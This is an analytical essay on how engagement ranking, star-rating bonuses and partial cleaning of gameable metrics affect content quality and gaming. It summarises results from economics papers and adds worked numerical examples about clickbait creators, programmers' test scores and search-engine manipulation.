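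A demanding user loses much less quality. If α is −0.5, she refuses everything below a quality of 0.5, so creators have to invest in quality before clickbait helps them. The average quality she consumes falls from 0.58 to 0.51 as γ rises from 0 to 0.5.

### Engagement, quality and random ranking compared

Immorlica and colleagues compare engagement ranking with their ideal, ranking by quality alone. They prove in Theorem 5 that when all users are alike, engagement ranking delivers as much quality as the ideal if clickbait takes creators no effort (γ = 0), and strictly less if it takes any (γ > 0). When γ is 0, every creator uses as much clickbait as the user will accept, so quality alone decides who wins.

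They also compare engagement ranking with a much cruder rule, where the platform picks at random among the videos a user would accept. When α is above 0, a video made with no effort is already acceptable and a better one is no more likely to be chosen, so creators put no effort into quality or clickbait. The user gets α. By Theorem 9, when all users are alike, this is strictly more than she gets under engagement ranking. If α is 0 or negative, she gets nothing under either rule.

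With two creators, t = 1 and α = 1, the averages are:

| Ranking rule | Quality | Clickbait | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Engagement, γ = 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Engagement, γ = 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Free clickbait therefore matches the ideal on quality but is the worst of the four for the user. Random choice gives her the lowest-quality videos but leaves her much better off than engagement ranking does. Raising γ towards 1 would bring her welfare under engagement ranking up to 0.33, only a third of what random choice gives her.

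Experiments on real platforms fit Theorem 9 poorly. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) reports that people with feeds ranked by engagement consistently stayed with the platform longer and spent more time on it than people with unranked, chronological feeds. They could be spending more time because the content is hard to stop watching, but long-run retention is harder to explain if ranking leaves them worse off. The poor fit may be because a real feed matches videos to each person's interests, whereas Theorem 9 assumes that users are all alike and a video is equally good for everyone. The experiments also change the feed for only some users, which leaves creators' incentives much the same, so they don't measure how creators would adjust if the whole platform changed its ranking rule.

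### When users differ

Making clickbait as easy as possible to produce isn't enough to protect quality when some users tolerate more clickbait than others, although Theorem 4 might suggest that a platform should do this. Suppose half of users have t = 1 and the other half t = 2, with α = 1, two creators, and clickbait that takes no effort to produce. A creator who adds enough clickbait to compete for the more tolerant half loses the other half.

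In equilibrium, each creator is equally likely to aim at either half of the users. She picks a quality between 0 and 0.5 if she aims at the less tolerant half, and between 0 and 0.25 if she aims at the more tolerant half. A quarter of the time, both creators aim at the more tolerant half, and the less tolerant users watch nothing. The average quality that users consume is about 0.20, compared with 0.67 if the platform ranked by quality alone. These numbers follow from the two-type equilibrium that Immorlica and colleagues derive.

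Quality drops because competition weakens. When users are identical, the two creators spend the whole prize trying to beat each other and expect no profit. When there are two separate audiences, each creator can expect to keep a quarter of the prize, because half the time their rival targets the other audience.

More kinds of user make this worse. Proposition 6 shows that with N kinds whose tolerances are far enough apart, the average quality consumed under engagement ranking is at most 1/N, even when clickbait takes no effort to make. With ten kinds, that is at most 0.1, while ranking by quality alone still delivers 2/3.

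Ranking by engagement can also hurt a platform that cares only about engagement. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case with many kinds of user in which it produces less engagement than ranking by quality would. Choosing the most engaging acceptable video maximizes engagement for any fixed set of videos, but creators respond to the split audience by making less engaging ones. If all users are alike, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality.

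Differences between users don't always make them worse off. In the watch-time version with two kinds of user, engagement ranking can leave users better off on average than random choice if their tolerances are close. A video made for the less tolerant user contains less clickbait than the more tolerant user would accept, so the more tolerant user gets some benefit from it. When the tolerances are far apart, random choice can be better again. Theorem 4 applies only to identical users, and Immorlica and colleagues don't prove that quality falls as γ rises when users differ.

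They suggest that a platform could approximate quality ranking by asking some users what they think of the content. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* explores a similar idea on Twitter. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but may have reinforced echo chambers. A survey-based score is also a proxy, and creators would adapt to it if a platform used it.

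### The Twitter data

Immorlica and colleagues check Theorem 3 against a dataset that Milli and colleagues published in 2023. It contains answers from 1,730 Twitter users, who looked at the top ten tweets in their personalized feed and the top ten in a chronological one. For each tweet they rated how angry the author seemed, from 0 to 4, and marked whether it was political.

Immorlica and colleagues use a tweet's anger rating as their measure of gaming, reasoning that anger attracts engagement and makes reading less pleasant. They measure quality by the number of favorites, or "heart" reactions, a tweet received, and compute rank correlations between anger and favorites. A correlation of 1 would mean angrier tweets always had more favorites, and 0 would mean no consistent tendency either way.

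| | All tweets | Political | Non-political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized feed | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| Chronological feed | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.004 |

All six correlations are positive, and all but the last are statistically significant. They are higher for political tweets, which the authors expected because anger drives more engagement there. The authors also plotted the distribution of favorites at each level of anger. Angrier tweets tended to have more favorites across the whole range, again more clearly for political tweets.

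The correlations are weak, though. Even the largest, 0.138, means anger accounts for less than 2% of the variation in how tweets rank by favorites. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the anger scale differently from one another, which would make the relationship look weaker than it is. In the personalized feed, the correlation is higher for all tweets together than for political or non-political tweets alone. Part of that correlation therefore probably comes from political tweets being both angrier and more popular than others, rather than from authors combining anger with quality.

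Anger is a reasonable measure of gaming, at least in politics. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a randomized experiment in which Twitter's engagement ranking showed people more tweets that were emotionally charged and hostile to their political opponents than a chronological feed did. These tweets made people feel worse about those opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected.

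Favorites are a much more doubtful measure of quality. They are a form of engagement, so if anger makes readers more likely to favorite a tweet, anger and favorites will rise together even when every tweet is equally good. Immorlica and colleagues expect better tweets to get more favorites when anger is held constant, but the correlation between anger and favorites doesn't control for anything, including the author's number of followers. They also report that favorites rise with many other emotions, including positive ones. Happiness isn't an obvious way to game readers, so the data may only show that emotional tweets are more popular.

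*Ranking by Engagement* takes almost the opposite view, arguing that engagement and quality are negatively related because engagement measures immediate appeal, and that the content with the highest predicted engagement is very often clickbait, spam, scams or misinformation. If so, favorites might even be negatively related to quality. This view also conflicts with Theorem 3, which implies that among videos for identical users, the most engaging one is never worse than the others. A scam can be an exception, because its victims find out how bad it is only after they have engaged with it.

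Theorem 3 also doesn't imply any particular correlation across a whole feed, because readers differ in what they tolerate. The Twitter data fit the theorem, but they fit simpler explanations equally well, such as famous people posting angrier tweets.

The data don't test Theorem 4, which concerns what happens when gaming becomes harder or easier, because they describe tweets from a setting where that difficulty didn't change. A test would need an event that made gaming harder or easier for some authors and not for others, along with a measure of quality that anger can't raise.

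### The case for publishing the ranking formula

Secrecy raises γ, so by Theorem 4 it should lower quality. Immorlica and colleagues therefore argue that publishing a ranking formula should improve what people consume. They suggest that Twitter's 2023 release of its algorithm may have this effect and encourage other platforms to release theirs. In the example with t = 1 and α = 0, a release that lowered γ from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise the winner's quality from 0.44 to 0.53, whereas the case for secrecy implies that quality would fall.

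The argument depends on how secrecy affects the cost of gaming. In the model, γ is the cost per unit of gaming, so a higher γ adds to a creator's burden each time she adds clickbait. Learning a formula is closer to a one-off effort. Once a creator has found out that a certain kind of thumbnail works, the hundredth thumbnail takes her no more effort than it would if the platform had published the rule. Secrecy then mainly determines who has the resources to learn the formula, and Theorem 4 doesn't cover how that affects quality. The theorem applies more directly if the platform keeps changing the formula, because creators then have to keep spending resources to find out what works.

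Users must also be able to refuse the resulting videos for publishing the formula to raise quality. Making clickbait easier to produce raises quality in this model only because a creator who wants to use more of it has to offer a better video, or users won't watch. If the formula reveals a trick that users never notice, such as a way to buy fake clicks, she can use it without improving her videos.

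Even if quality rises, users may not benefit. With α = 1, publishing a formula that lowers γ from 0.5 to 0 raises quality from 0.14 to 0.67 but lowers the user's welfare from 0.08 to 0, because creators make much better videos and then add enough clickbait to cancel the improvement. The recommendation to publish therefore makes more sense for a platform or regulator that values quality even when users don't benefit, for instance because accurate news helps people who never read it, than for one that wants to please the audience.

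Consumers may also respond to transparency. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026) models a platform that influences which product consumers see and buy. Making its recommendation algorithm transparent benefits the platform but can harm both the consumers who search and the "captive" ones, who always buy the product it makes prominent. When consumers would gain from transparency about how the platform displays products, extending it to the recommendation algorithm reverses the gain. This harm comes from what consumers believe and buy rather than from creators' spending, so it could occur even if publishing the algorithm improved the content.

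## Why the effect depends on how scores are turned into rewards

The lone creator in the one-agent example earned a fixed amount per point, while the competing creators earned nothing unless they came first. Lazear and Rosen (1981) similarly compared piece rates, which pay workers for what they produce, with pay by rank. They argued that paying by rank changes what an employer has to measure and what risks workers bear, so it is sometimes the better scheme.

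Gans and Kominers apply this contrast to attempts to clean up a gameable metric. According to their abstract, partly cleaning the metric raises gaming when evaluations set prices and gameable variation dominates the metric, but cleaning always lowers average gaming when evaluations fill a fixed number of places by rank.

### When scores set prices

A small example, which is an illustration and not Gans and Kominers' own model, shows how cleaning can backfire. Suppose employers hire programmers by their scores on an online test. A score depends on skill, q, and on familiarity with the test's format, z, which is useless at work:

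score = q + κz

Both vary across programmers, equally and independently. Each programmer can raise q by practising programming, or game the test by practising test tricks, which raises z. Employers see only the score, and competition forces them to pay each programmer a wage equal to the skill they expect from her score.

An extra point is therefore worth only as much as employers trust it. If q and z each have a variance of 1, a regression of skill on scores gives:

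trust = 1/(1 + κ²)

return to gaming = κ × trust = κ/(1 + κ²)

At κ = 3, familiarity contributes nine times as much variance to the scores as skill does. One more point predicts only 0.1 more skill and adds 0.1 to pay, so a unit of gaming, which adds three points, is worth 0.3. If the test's designers cut κ to 1, a unit of gaming adds only one point, but employers now pay 0.5 for that point. Gaming the test therefore pays more than before, even though the test is much harder to game.

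If the designers cut κ again, to 0.5, the return to gaming drops to 0.4, because trust rises only from 0.5 to 0.8 while the points from gaming halve. The return peaks at κ = 1, where skill and familiarity contribute equally to the variance. Above that level, gameable variation dominates, which is the condition Gans and Kominers give for the backfire. They also explain it by trust in the metric rising faster than exposure to gaming falls. Designers who start at κ = 3 would have to cut κ below 1/3 to bring the return to gaming below its starting level.

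The extra gaming doesn't help the programmers. They all face the same return, so if gaming is equally hard for all of them, they all add the same amount. Employers expect this and subtract it, but a programmer who stopped would look less skilled than she is.

The backfire happens only if pay per point rises with trust in the scores. A platform that pays creators a fixed rate per view doesn't raise the rate when views become a better sign of quality, so a lower κ always reduces the return to gaming there. In the programmer example, raising the gaming cost γ doesn't cause the backfire either. Programmers would all game less, but their differences in familiarity would still blur the scores as much as before, so trust wouldn't change.

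Complete cleaning is also safe, since gaming earns nothing at κ = 0. Gans and Kominers examine such a case in *What Does A Grade Mean?*, where students can improve their records by choosing easier courses. If a university adjusts grades exactly for difficulty, it removes the direct incentive to choose easier courses and one way that competition for enrolment inflates grades. But exact adjustment isn't always possible. When each course sets its own cutoffs for letter grades, you can't tell from grades alone whether a course is hard or its teacher is strict. The university might then correct grades only partially, which could increase gaming if employers set wages by grades.

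### When scores fill places

Suppose instead that a training course uses the same test to choose 500 of 1,000 applicants. How much the admissions office trusts the test no longer matters, because the office takes the top 500 either way. An extra point now helps an applicant by moving her past rivals, and it moves her past more of them when scores are close together.

The standard deviation of the scores is √(1 + κ²). If applicants don't know exactly where they will stand, then up to a constant:

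return to gaming = κ/√(1 + κ²)

Cutting κ from 3 to 1 narrows the spread from 3.16 to 1.41, which slightly more than doubles the value of each point. But a unit of gaming now adds one point instead of three, so the return to gaming falls. Gans and Kominers call the value of a point in such a market the "rank price".

| | κ = 3 | κ = 1 | κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to gaming, scores set prices | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
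| Return to gaming, scores fill places | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Return to quality, scores set prices | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Return to quality, scores fill places | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

(The constant left out of the formula for places means that only changes along a row are meaningful, not comparisons between prices and places.)

Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, show that effort falls when noise becomes more dispersed in a stricter sense than having higher variance. Higher variance alone doesn't necessarily reduce effort. If the scores here are normally distributed, the distinction makes no difference, because changing κ stretches or squeezes the whole distribution without altering its shape.

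Average gaming can also hide differences between people, so a fall in the average doesn't show whose work has changed. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) models a contest in which people divide their effort between creative work and mechanistic work (routine execution). When mechanistic effort adds more to measured performance, more low-ability contestants do only mechanistic work. Competition leads low-ability contestants to shift effort from creative to mechanistic work, and high-ability contestants to do more of both.

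The table also assumes that the value of a place doesn't depend on how clean the test is. That may be wrong for a selective course whose graduates earn more because employers trust its admissions. Suppose a place is worth the expected difference in skill between admitted and rejected applicants. With normally distributed scores, this difference is proportional to 1/√(1 + κ²). Multiplying it by the return to gaming in the contest for places gives κ/(1 + κ²), the same formula as for prices. Partial cleaning can then backfire even though the course admits a fixed number of applicants by rank.

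### More gaming with more quality, and less with less

In the table, the return to quality rises as κ falls, whether scores set prices or fill places. When scores set prices, cutting κ from 3 to 1 raises the return to gaming by two thirds but multiplies the return to quality by five. If the two efforts have separate costs of q²/2 and g²/2, where q and g are now the amounts programmers add, each effort rises in proportion to its return. The value of the added quality minus the cost of all effort rises from 0.05 at κ = 3 to 0.25 at κ = 1 and 0.40 at κ = 0.5. Because gaming also increases after the first cut, an employer who measured only test tricks would conclude that the cut had failed.

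The fall in quality in the creators' contest, which follows from the theorem of Immorlica and colleagues, does not contradict Gans and Kominers' finding that cleaning never backfires where scores decide who gets a place. That finding is about gaming, not quality. In the creators' contest, gaming and quality fall together because of the users' tolerance limit. The programmers face no such limit, so they can use fewer tricks without cutting back on skill.

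The two results also concern different kinds of hardening. In the creators' contest, lowering κ, the weight of clickbait in the ranking, has no effect while κ stays above γ, provided all users are alike. Clickbait still costs creators less per point gained, so they make the same videos. In the example with t = 1, α = 0 and γ = 0.5, the winner's quality stays at 0.44 as κ falls from 1 to just above 0.5. Below 0.5, creators drop clickbait and quality jumps to 0.67. The damage in that model therefore comes from making clickbait more costly, not from giving it less weight in the ranking.

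Gaming may also matter by changing who gets which position. Gans and Kominers report that a "prize-curvature index" determines when gaming improves or harms this sorting, and when a perfectly clean metric would sort people worse than an imperfect one. So even someone who cares only about sorting cannot assume that less gaming is better.

### Using a score less than the data justify

The employers discussed so far give a score exactly as much weight as its accuracy justifies. A decision-maker with enough control over the rules can do better by giving it less. Frankel and Kartik (2021) prove this in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* for a designer who wants rewards to match the quality of each person or website as closely as possible.

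Take a search engine that estimates the relevance of websites from their text and metadata. Let q be a site's true relevance and a its owner's skill at search engine optimization, meaning changes that make a page rank higher. The search engine gives the score a weight w, and m measures how easy scores are to manipulate:

score = q + m·w·a

estimate of relevance = w × score + a constant

The estimate determines how prominently a site appears. A larger w makes manipulation more rewarding, so owners do more of it. Because some owners are better at manipulation than others, the scores then become less informative about relevance. If all owners were equally good at it, the search engine could subtract the same amount from every score and lose no information.

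Suppose q and a each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, and m is 1. Nobody manipulates the score before the search engine uses it, so a regression gives a weight of 1. Once the search engine adopts that weight, owners manipulate the score, and a new regression gives 0.5. At 0.5 owners manipulate less, and the next regression gives 0.8. Further rounds settle at about 0.68, where a regression on the resulting data gives the weight already in use. Frankel and Kartik show that the most accurate weight is lower, at about 0.59.

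This is because lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 removes much more error than it adds. The search engine's total error is the error due to relevance information missing from the score, plus the error from not making the best use of the score. A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the score, so a slight departure from it adds very little error, while the error from manipulation falls at a steady rate as the weight falls. In this example, lowering the weight by 0.01 removes about 0.0064 of error from manipulation and adds about 0.0004 from underuse. Lowering it to 0.59 reduces the total error from 0.318 to 0.289, or by 9%.

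The search engine has to commit to the lower weight, 0.59. Once owners have responded to that weight, the data justify a weight of 0.74, and an engineer who sees only those data will want to raise it. If the search engine raises the weight, owners will learn to expect the higher one and manipulate more.

A competitive market can't easily make this commitment. Frankel and Kartik point out that a single bank that underuses credit data, or a single college that underuses test results, puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals. They therefore expect a market with many small decision-makers to end up at 0.68 in an example like this one. A dominant search engine can choose 0.59, and a government could in principle push a market toward that value.

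Making the score harder to manipulate reduces manipulation here even if the weight is adjusted to fit the data. Halving m from 2 to 1 raises the weight from 0.50 to 0.68 and cuts manipulation per unit of manipulation skill from 1 to 0.68. This differs from the programmers' test because all the distortion in the search engine's data comes from current manipulation, so the search engine can trust the score more only if that manipulation falls. Employers could trust the programming test more without any fall in gaming, because existing differences in familiarity affected scores on the cleaner test less.

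Frankel and Kartik hold quality fixed, so their result concerns how well a designer identifies good websites, not how many good websites people build. They note that a designer who wants more effort from people has a reason to raise the weight, which could reverse their advice. In the one-agent example with independent activities, cutting the pay per point by 13% (from 0.68 to 0.59, for example) also cuts quality by 13%. The advice is therefore better suited to a search engine that ranks existing pages than to a platform trying to get creators to improve their work.

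Skill at gaming is sometimes worth finding, since a student who prepares well for an admissions test may also prepare well for later exams. In the example with m = 1, Frankel and Kartik's formula implies that a college should give the score more than the market weight if skill at preparing makes up more than about 38% of what the college is looking for.

They also leave the burden of manipulation out of the main result. A government that cares about this burden has another reason to make its rules less sensitive to the score. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, study this burden where authorities allocate goods such as school seats by scores that people can falsify. Parents, for example, give false addresses to get their children into sought-after schools. Even when a rule takes falsification into account and allocates goods as efficiently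 as possible, it typically still leads people to falsify, which places a heavy burden on those involved. Perez-Richet and Skreta characterize the best rules under which nobody falsifies. Under a certain condition, these are also the best rules overall for a planner who values both efficiency and people's welfare.

### Bonuses attached to the score itself

When scores determine prices, buyers' distrust of the scores limits gaming. If more people game a score in ways that make it less informative, each point adds less to the price. A platform weakens this limit when it gives a badge or extra visibility to everyone with a certain score, because that bonus stays the same even if the score becomes less informative.

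*Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026) models this with sellers on a platform. Each seller has a fixed quality, high or low, and an honest rating that is higher on average for high-quality sellers. Sellers can pay for fake reviews to raise the rating that buyers see, and some can do so more cheaply than others. Buyers understand all this and judge each rating by the share of high-quality sellers among those who display it. Nguyen calls this share the rating's credibility. Sellers earn more when their rating is more credible, and they may also receive a bonus for a particular number of stars.

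Without such a bonus, a higher rating in this model is always more credible than the one below it, even if fake reviews are cheap. Suppose 5.0 were no more credible than 4.9 and carried no extra reward. Nobody would pay for fake reviews to get from 4.9 to 5.0. The only sellers at 5.0 would be those who had earned it, and they would be better on average than the sellers at 4.9, so 5.0 would be more credible after all.

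A large bonus for a 5.0 rating can make 5.0 a less reliable sign of quality than 4.9. Sellers with widely varying honest ratings then find it worthwhile to buy fake reviews to reach 5.0, which brings the average quality of sellers at that rating closer to the average for all sellers. Hardly anybody still pays to reach 4.9, so the few sellers who remain there mostly earned it. Nguyen illustrates this using invented parameters, with seven ratings from 4.4 to 5.0 and equal numbers of high- and low-quality sellers. To display a 5.0, a seller with an honest 4.4 needs eleven fake reviews per honest one, and a seller with an honest 4.9 needs one.

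| Bonus for displaying 5.0 | High-quality share at 4.9 | High-quality share at 5.0 | Sellers displaying 5.0 | Value of ratings to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 79% | 16% | 0.0285 |
| 2 | 80% | 65% | 50% | 0.0242 |
| 16 | 81% | 53% | 93% | 0.0050 |
| 100 | 81% | 50% | over 99.9% | 0.0000015 |

The last column gives a buyer's average gain from seeing the rating, when a high-quality product is worth 1 to her and a low-quality one is worth 0. At a bonus of 100, a rating of 4.9 still suggests high quality, but almost no seller displays it. Buyers see a 5.0 nearly every time and correctly discount it, but they can't tell which sellers earned it. Nguyen proves that beyond a certain bonus, about 14.8 in this example, each further increase makes the ratings less useful for any decision a buyer might face. The losses at smaller bonuses are numerical results for this example only.

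Making fake reviews more expensive slows the loss of information in this model. A reward that doesn't jump at one score also slows the loss, at least in the cases Nguyen computed. When rewards rose by equal steps along the scale, credibility rose with the rating at all seven step sizes tried.

The model assumes that among sellers with the same honest rating, good and bad ones are equally likely to buy reviews. Nguyen cites research on purchased Amazon reviews which suggests that mostly low-quality products use them. That is compatible with the model if those products start from lower ratings. But if bad sellers are more willing to cheat than good sellers with the same honest rating, then whether a seller cheats is evidence of its quality, and the proof that larger bonuses make ratings less useful no longer applies. The model also leaves out the usual reason for offering a bonus, which is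 to motivate better service. If enough sellers improved their service to earn the bonus, a platform could gain from it even if it misled no buyers and informed very few.

Nguyen also describes a way to reward ratings without making higher ones less credible. The platform divides a fixed amount of extra visibility according to each rating's credibility instead of its number of stars. If too many sellers reach 5.0, that rating becomes less credible and brings less visibility, which restores the limit that a fixed bonus removes. To apply this rule, the platform needs an estimate of quality that doesn't come from the star ratings, such as one based on independent audits or complaint records.

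## Which assumptions decide whether quality rises or falls

When gaming becomes harder, a creator can get more of her score from quality and less from gaming. This substitution effect raises quality. She can also aim for a lower score because each point now takes more effort, and this scale effect lowers quality.

quality = score × share of the score that comes from quality

The examples below change one assumption at a time to show which effect is larger. They are illustrations worked out from the models above, not published results. The gaming sensitivity κ is 1 unless stated otherwise.

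### Creators who can game as much as they like

Suppose a creator's effort is q²/2 + γg²/2, so each further unit of quality or gaming takes more effort than the last. To reach a given score with the least effort, she chooses q = γg, where one more point takes the same effort either way. Quality's share of her score is then γ/(1 + γ). Doubling γ from 0.25 to 0.5 raises that share from a fifth to a third however the platform rewards her, though the scale effect depends on the reward.

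If the platform pays everyone who reaches a pass mark m, her score stays at m and there is no scale effect:

q = γm/(1 + γ)

Her quality rises by two thirds, the same as the share. (If passing becomes too expensive to be worthwhile, she gives up and her quality drops to zero.)

If the platform pays her b for each point, her score is b(1 + γ)/γ. With b = 1, doubling γ from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts her score from 5 to 3. The two effects cancel exactly, so her quality stays at b, as it did for the lone creator whose activities were independent.

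Now let two creators compete for a prize of 1. A score of s costs γs²/(2(1 + γ)), and as in the earlier contests each creator's spending x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Spending x buys a quality of √(2γx/(1 + γ)). Averaging over the winner's spending, which again has a density of 2x, gives:

winner's mean quality = 0.8√(2γ/(1 + γ))

Doubling γ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the winner's average score by 23%, from 2.53 to 1.96. But quality's share of the score rises by two thirds, so quality rises from 0.51 to 0.65. Competition alone therefore doesn't reverse the usual result. The scale effect is weaker here than with pay per point because each creator still spends half the prize on average, whereas a creator paid per point spends less when γ rises.

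### Users who refuse too much gaming

The next case adds a tolerance limit of g = tq, with α at 0. While γt is below 1, a creator with these costs would like to game more than the user allows, so she stays at the limit. Quality then makes up 1/(1 + t) of her score whatever γ is, so raising γ no longer has a substitution effect, only a scale effect.

A pass mark has no scale effect either, so quality stays at m/(1 + t). Quality falls under pay per point or a contest. The table shows how quality changes when γ rises from 0.25 to 0.5, with t, m, b and the prize all equal to 1.

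| Reward | No tolerance limit | Tolerance limit |
|---|---|---|
| One creator, pass mark | 0.20 → 0.33 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| One creator, paid per point | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.60 → 1.33 |
| Two creators, contest | 0.51 → 0.65 | 1.01 → 0.92 |

The tolerance limit reverses the result, since even a creator without rivals makes worse videos when the limit binds and she is paid per point. But the limit raises quality overall. At γ = 0.25, the contest winner's quality is about twice as high with the limit as without it, because a creator who wants to use clickbait has to make a better video to go with it. This advantage shrinks as γ rises, and at γ = 1 the winner's quality is 0.80 with or without the limit.

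The creators' game of Immorlica and colleagues uses straight-line costs, where only total effort matters. A lone creator paid by the point needs rising costs, or she would produce either nothing or an unlimited amount. If her cost is (q + γg)²/2, so that total effort is still all that counts, she produces:

q = b(1 + t)/(1 + γt)²

When b and t are both 1, her quality falls from 1.28 to 0.89 as γ rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Without the users' tolerance limit, she would invest only in gaming for any γ below 1, so in this case the limit is the only reason she invests in quality.

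The scale effect also explains why quality fell so much more in the creators' game when users would watch anyway (α = 1). In that case, creators add quality only at higher scores, so a creator who aims for a lower score cuts quality by a larger proportion than her score. When users are demanding (α below 0), creators add quality first, and those who aim lower keep most of it.

### When gaming stops paying

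In Theorem 4, quality falls as gaming gets harder. This holds only while clickbait gives a creator more engagement for her effort than quality does. Raising γ or lowering κ far enough can end that advantage, and quality then jumps.

If γ rises above 1, replacing a video's clickbait with an equal amount of quality leaves its score unchanged, lowers its cost and makes it more acceptable to every user. So nobody uses clickbait, and creators compete as they would if the platform ranked by quality alone. With t = 1 and α = 0, the winner's average quality jumps from about 0.33 to 0.67. If the user would watch anyway (α = 1), it jumps from almost zero to 0.67, and her welfare rises from 0.33 to 1.67. The same argument holds when users differ in tolerance, because no user objects to a video without clickbait.

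Getting there may require making the proxy much harder to game. A platform that starts at γ = 0.1 has to make clickbait more than ten times as hard. If it makes clickbait only five times as hard, the winner's quality drops from 0.61 to 0.44 (at t = 1 and α = 0).

The recovery is also sudden only because costs are linear. With the rising marginal costs in the table, a small amount of clickbait always has a low cost, so creators never drop it completely. In that contest, the winner's quality falls from 1.13 at γ = 0 to 0.80 at γ = 1, then recovers slowly, returning to its γ = 0.25 level only at γ = 4.

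The platform can instead lower κ. The outcome is the same once κ drops below γ, but the intermediate results differ. The next table uses total-effort costs, with t = 1 and α = 0.

| Reward | Start: γ = 0.5, κ = 1 | κ cut to just above 0.5 | γ raised to just below 1 | Gaming no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One creator, pass mark of 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| One creator, paid 1 per point | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
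| Two creators, contest | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

In the contest, every video is at the tolerance limit, so a video of quality q scores (1 + κt)q. Lowering κ reduces all scores by the same proportion. The videos' ranking and costs stay the same, so creators have no reason to change anything. With a pass mark, a lower κ means that the same clickbait is no longer enough for the video to pass, so the creator has to improve it. With pay per point, a lower κ just reduces what she earns for the same video.

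For a platform that ranks creators against each other and isn't sure it can make gaming unprofitable, lowering κ is therefore less risky than raising γ. If gaming stays profitable, lowering κ has done nothing, while raising γ has made the content worse. But the platform has to recognize clickbait to give it less weight, and if it marks down good videos by mistake, it also weakens the reward for quality.

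This comparison assumes that users are alike. If they differ, lowering κ can change which video ranks first while κ is still above γ. For example, one video might have quality 0.4 and clickbait 0.4, and another, made for more tolerant users, quality 0.3 and clickbait 0.6. At κ = 1, the tolerant users see the second video, which scores 0.9 against 0.8. At κ = 0.4, they see the first, which has higher quality and now scores 0.56 against 0.54. Creators would then adjust to the new ranking, and the example doesn't show what videos they would end up making.

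### Can users refuse a bad video in time?

The tolerance limit works only if somebody rejects a bad video before its creator gets paid. Immorlica and colleagues assume that users know what a video is worth to them before they consume it, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In their YouTube example, users click first and leave the platform if the experience is bad enough. The limit still works in that version because the platform knows which videos would drive each user away and doesn't recommend them.

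Real platforms predict this imperfectly, and nobody notices some tricks until they have worked. A misleading title can earn a click before the viewer finds out the video is worthless, and bought clicks don't involve a viewer. For tricks like these, the column without a tolerance limit is the better guide, so hardening the proxy should raise quality or leave it unchanged.

Which column applies can depend on what the platform counts. If it counts clicks, viewers find out how good a video is only after their click has been counted. If it counts only views that last several minutes, many disappointed viewers will leave before the creator earns anything.

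A platform could test for a limit by having independent reviewers rate videos, then showing each video with a plain title to some users and a sensational title to others. If the limit binds, the worst videos should get fewer viewers with sensational titles than with plain ones. If sensational titles attract just as many extra viewers to bad videos as to good ones, users aren't refusing anything. The platform could also compare the amount of clickbait per unit of quality before and after a change that makes clickbait harder. It should stay roughly the same if the limit binds and α is near 0, and fall if there is no limit.

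### Does the prize stay the same?

In the creators' game, one video wins the whole prize, but many platforms divide the money. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) compares rewards by rank with rewards in proportion to quality, both with a bounded total. Its model has no gaming, but we can add clickbait at the tolerance limit to see whether dividing the prize changes the result.

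If two creators with linear costs share a prize of 1 in proportion to their scores, each chooses a quality of 1/(4(1 + γt)). With t = 1, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 cuts quality from 0.25 to 0.17, a loss of one third. Quality falls by the same proportion in the winner-takes-all contest.

Quality also falls when creators are rewarded by rank. Zhu and colleagues prove that when creators are identical and rewards are small relative to costs, the average reward for each quality level in the equilibrium equals its cost. A higher γ multiplies the cost of every quality level by the same factor, so if cost is proportional to quality, every quality is divided by that factor, however the platform splits the prize. With three creators, α = 0 and t = 1, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the best video's average quality from 0.60 to 0.40 if first place takes the whole prize, and from 0.45 to 0.30 if the top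 two share it equally.

How prizes are divided still affects the level of quality. Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026), in *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, prove that giving everything to first place is best for the quality of what users see. If the aim is high average quality across everything creators make, and each improvement takes more effort than the last, the best rule is to give equal prizes to everyone except whoever comes last.

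But a ceiling on quality can remove the scale effect. In the model of Zhu and colleagues, no video can have a quality above 1, and if rewards are large enough, every creator makes perfect videos. In their example with three creators, the top two each get half the prize, a video costs (q + γg)/4, and clickbait is again capped at t = 1. Raising γ from 0 to 1/3 reduces only the creators' profits. At γ = 0.6, about 77% of videos are still perfect, but the rest have a quality of 0.5 or less. So hardening can leave quality unchanged at first and then split the content into excellent and poor videos.

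The total size of the prize matters more than how it is divided. In the creators' game, the winner's quality is proportional to the prize, so at t = 1 a 20% larger prize would make up for the loss from raising γ from 0.25 to 0.5. Advertisers might pay that much more if less clickbait made the platform more respectable.

The prize could also shrink as the score falls. In *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025), a creator receives a share of the engagement her work generates instead of a fixed sum. If the winner of the contest with rising costs were likewise paid a fixed amount per point of her score, a lower score would reduce both her prize and her chance of winning. Raising γ from 0.25 to 0.5 at t = 1 would then cut her quality by 17%, compared with 9% for a fixed prize.

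To check this assumption, a researcher could compare total payments to creators before and after a platform makes gaming harder, using a category of content that the change didn't affect as a control. If payments in the affected category change relative to the control, a change in quality could come from the different payments rather than from gaming being harder.

### Are creators alike?

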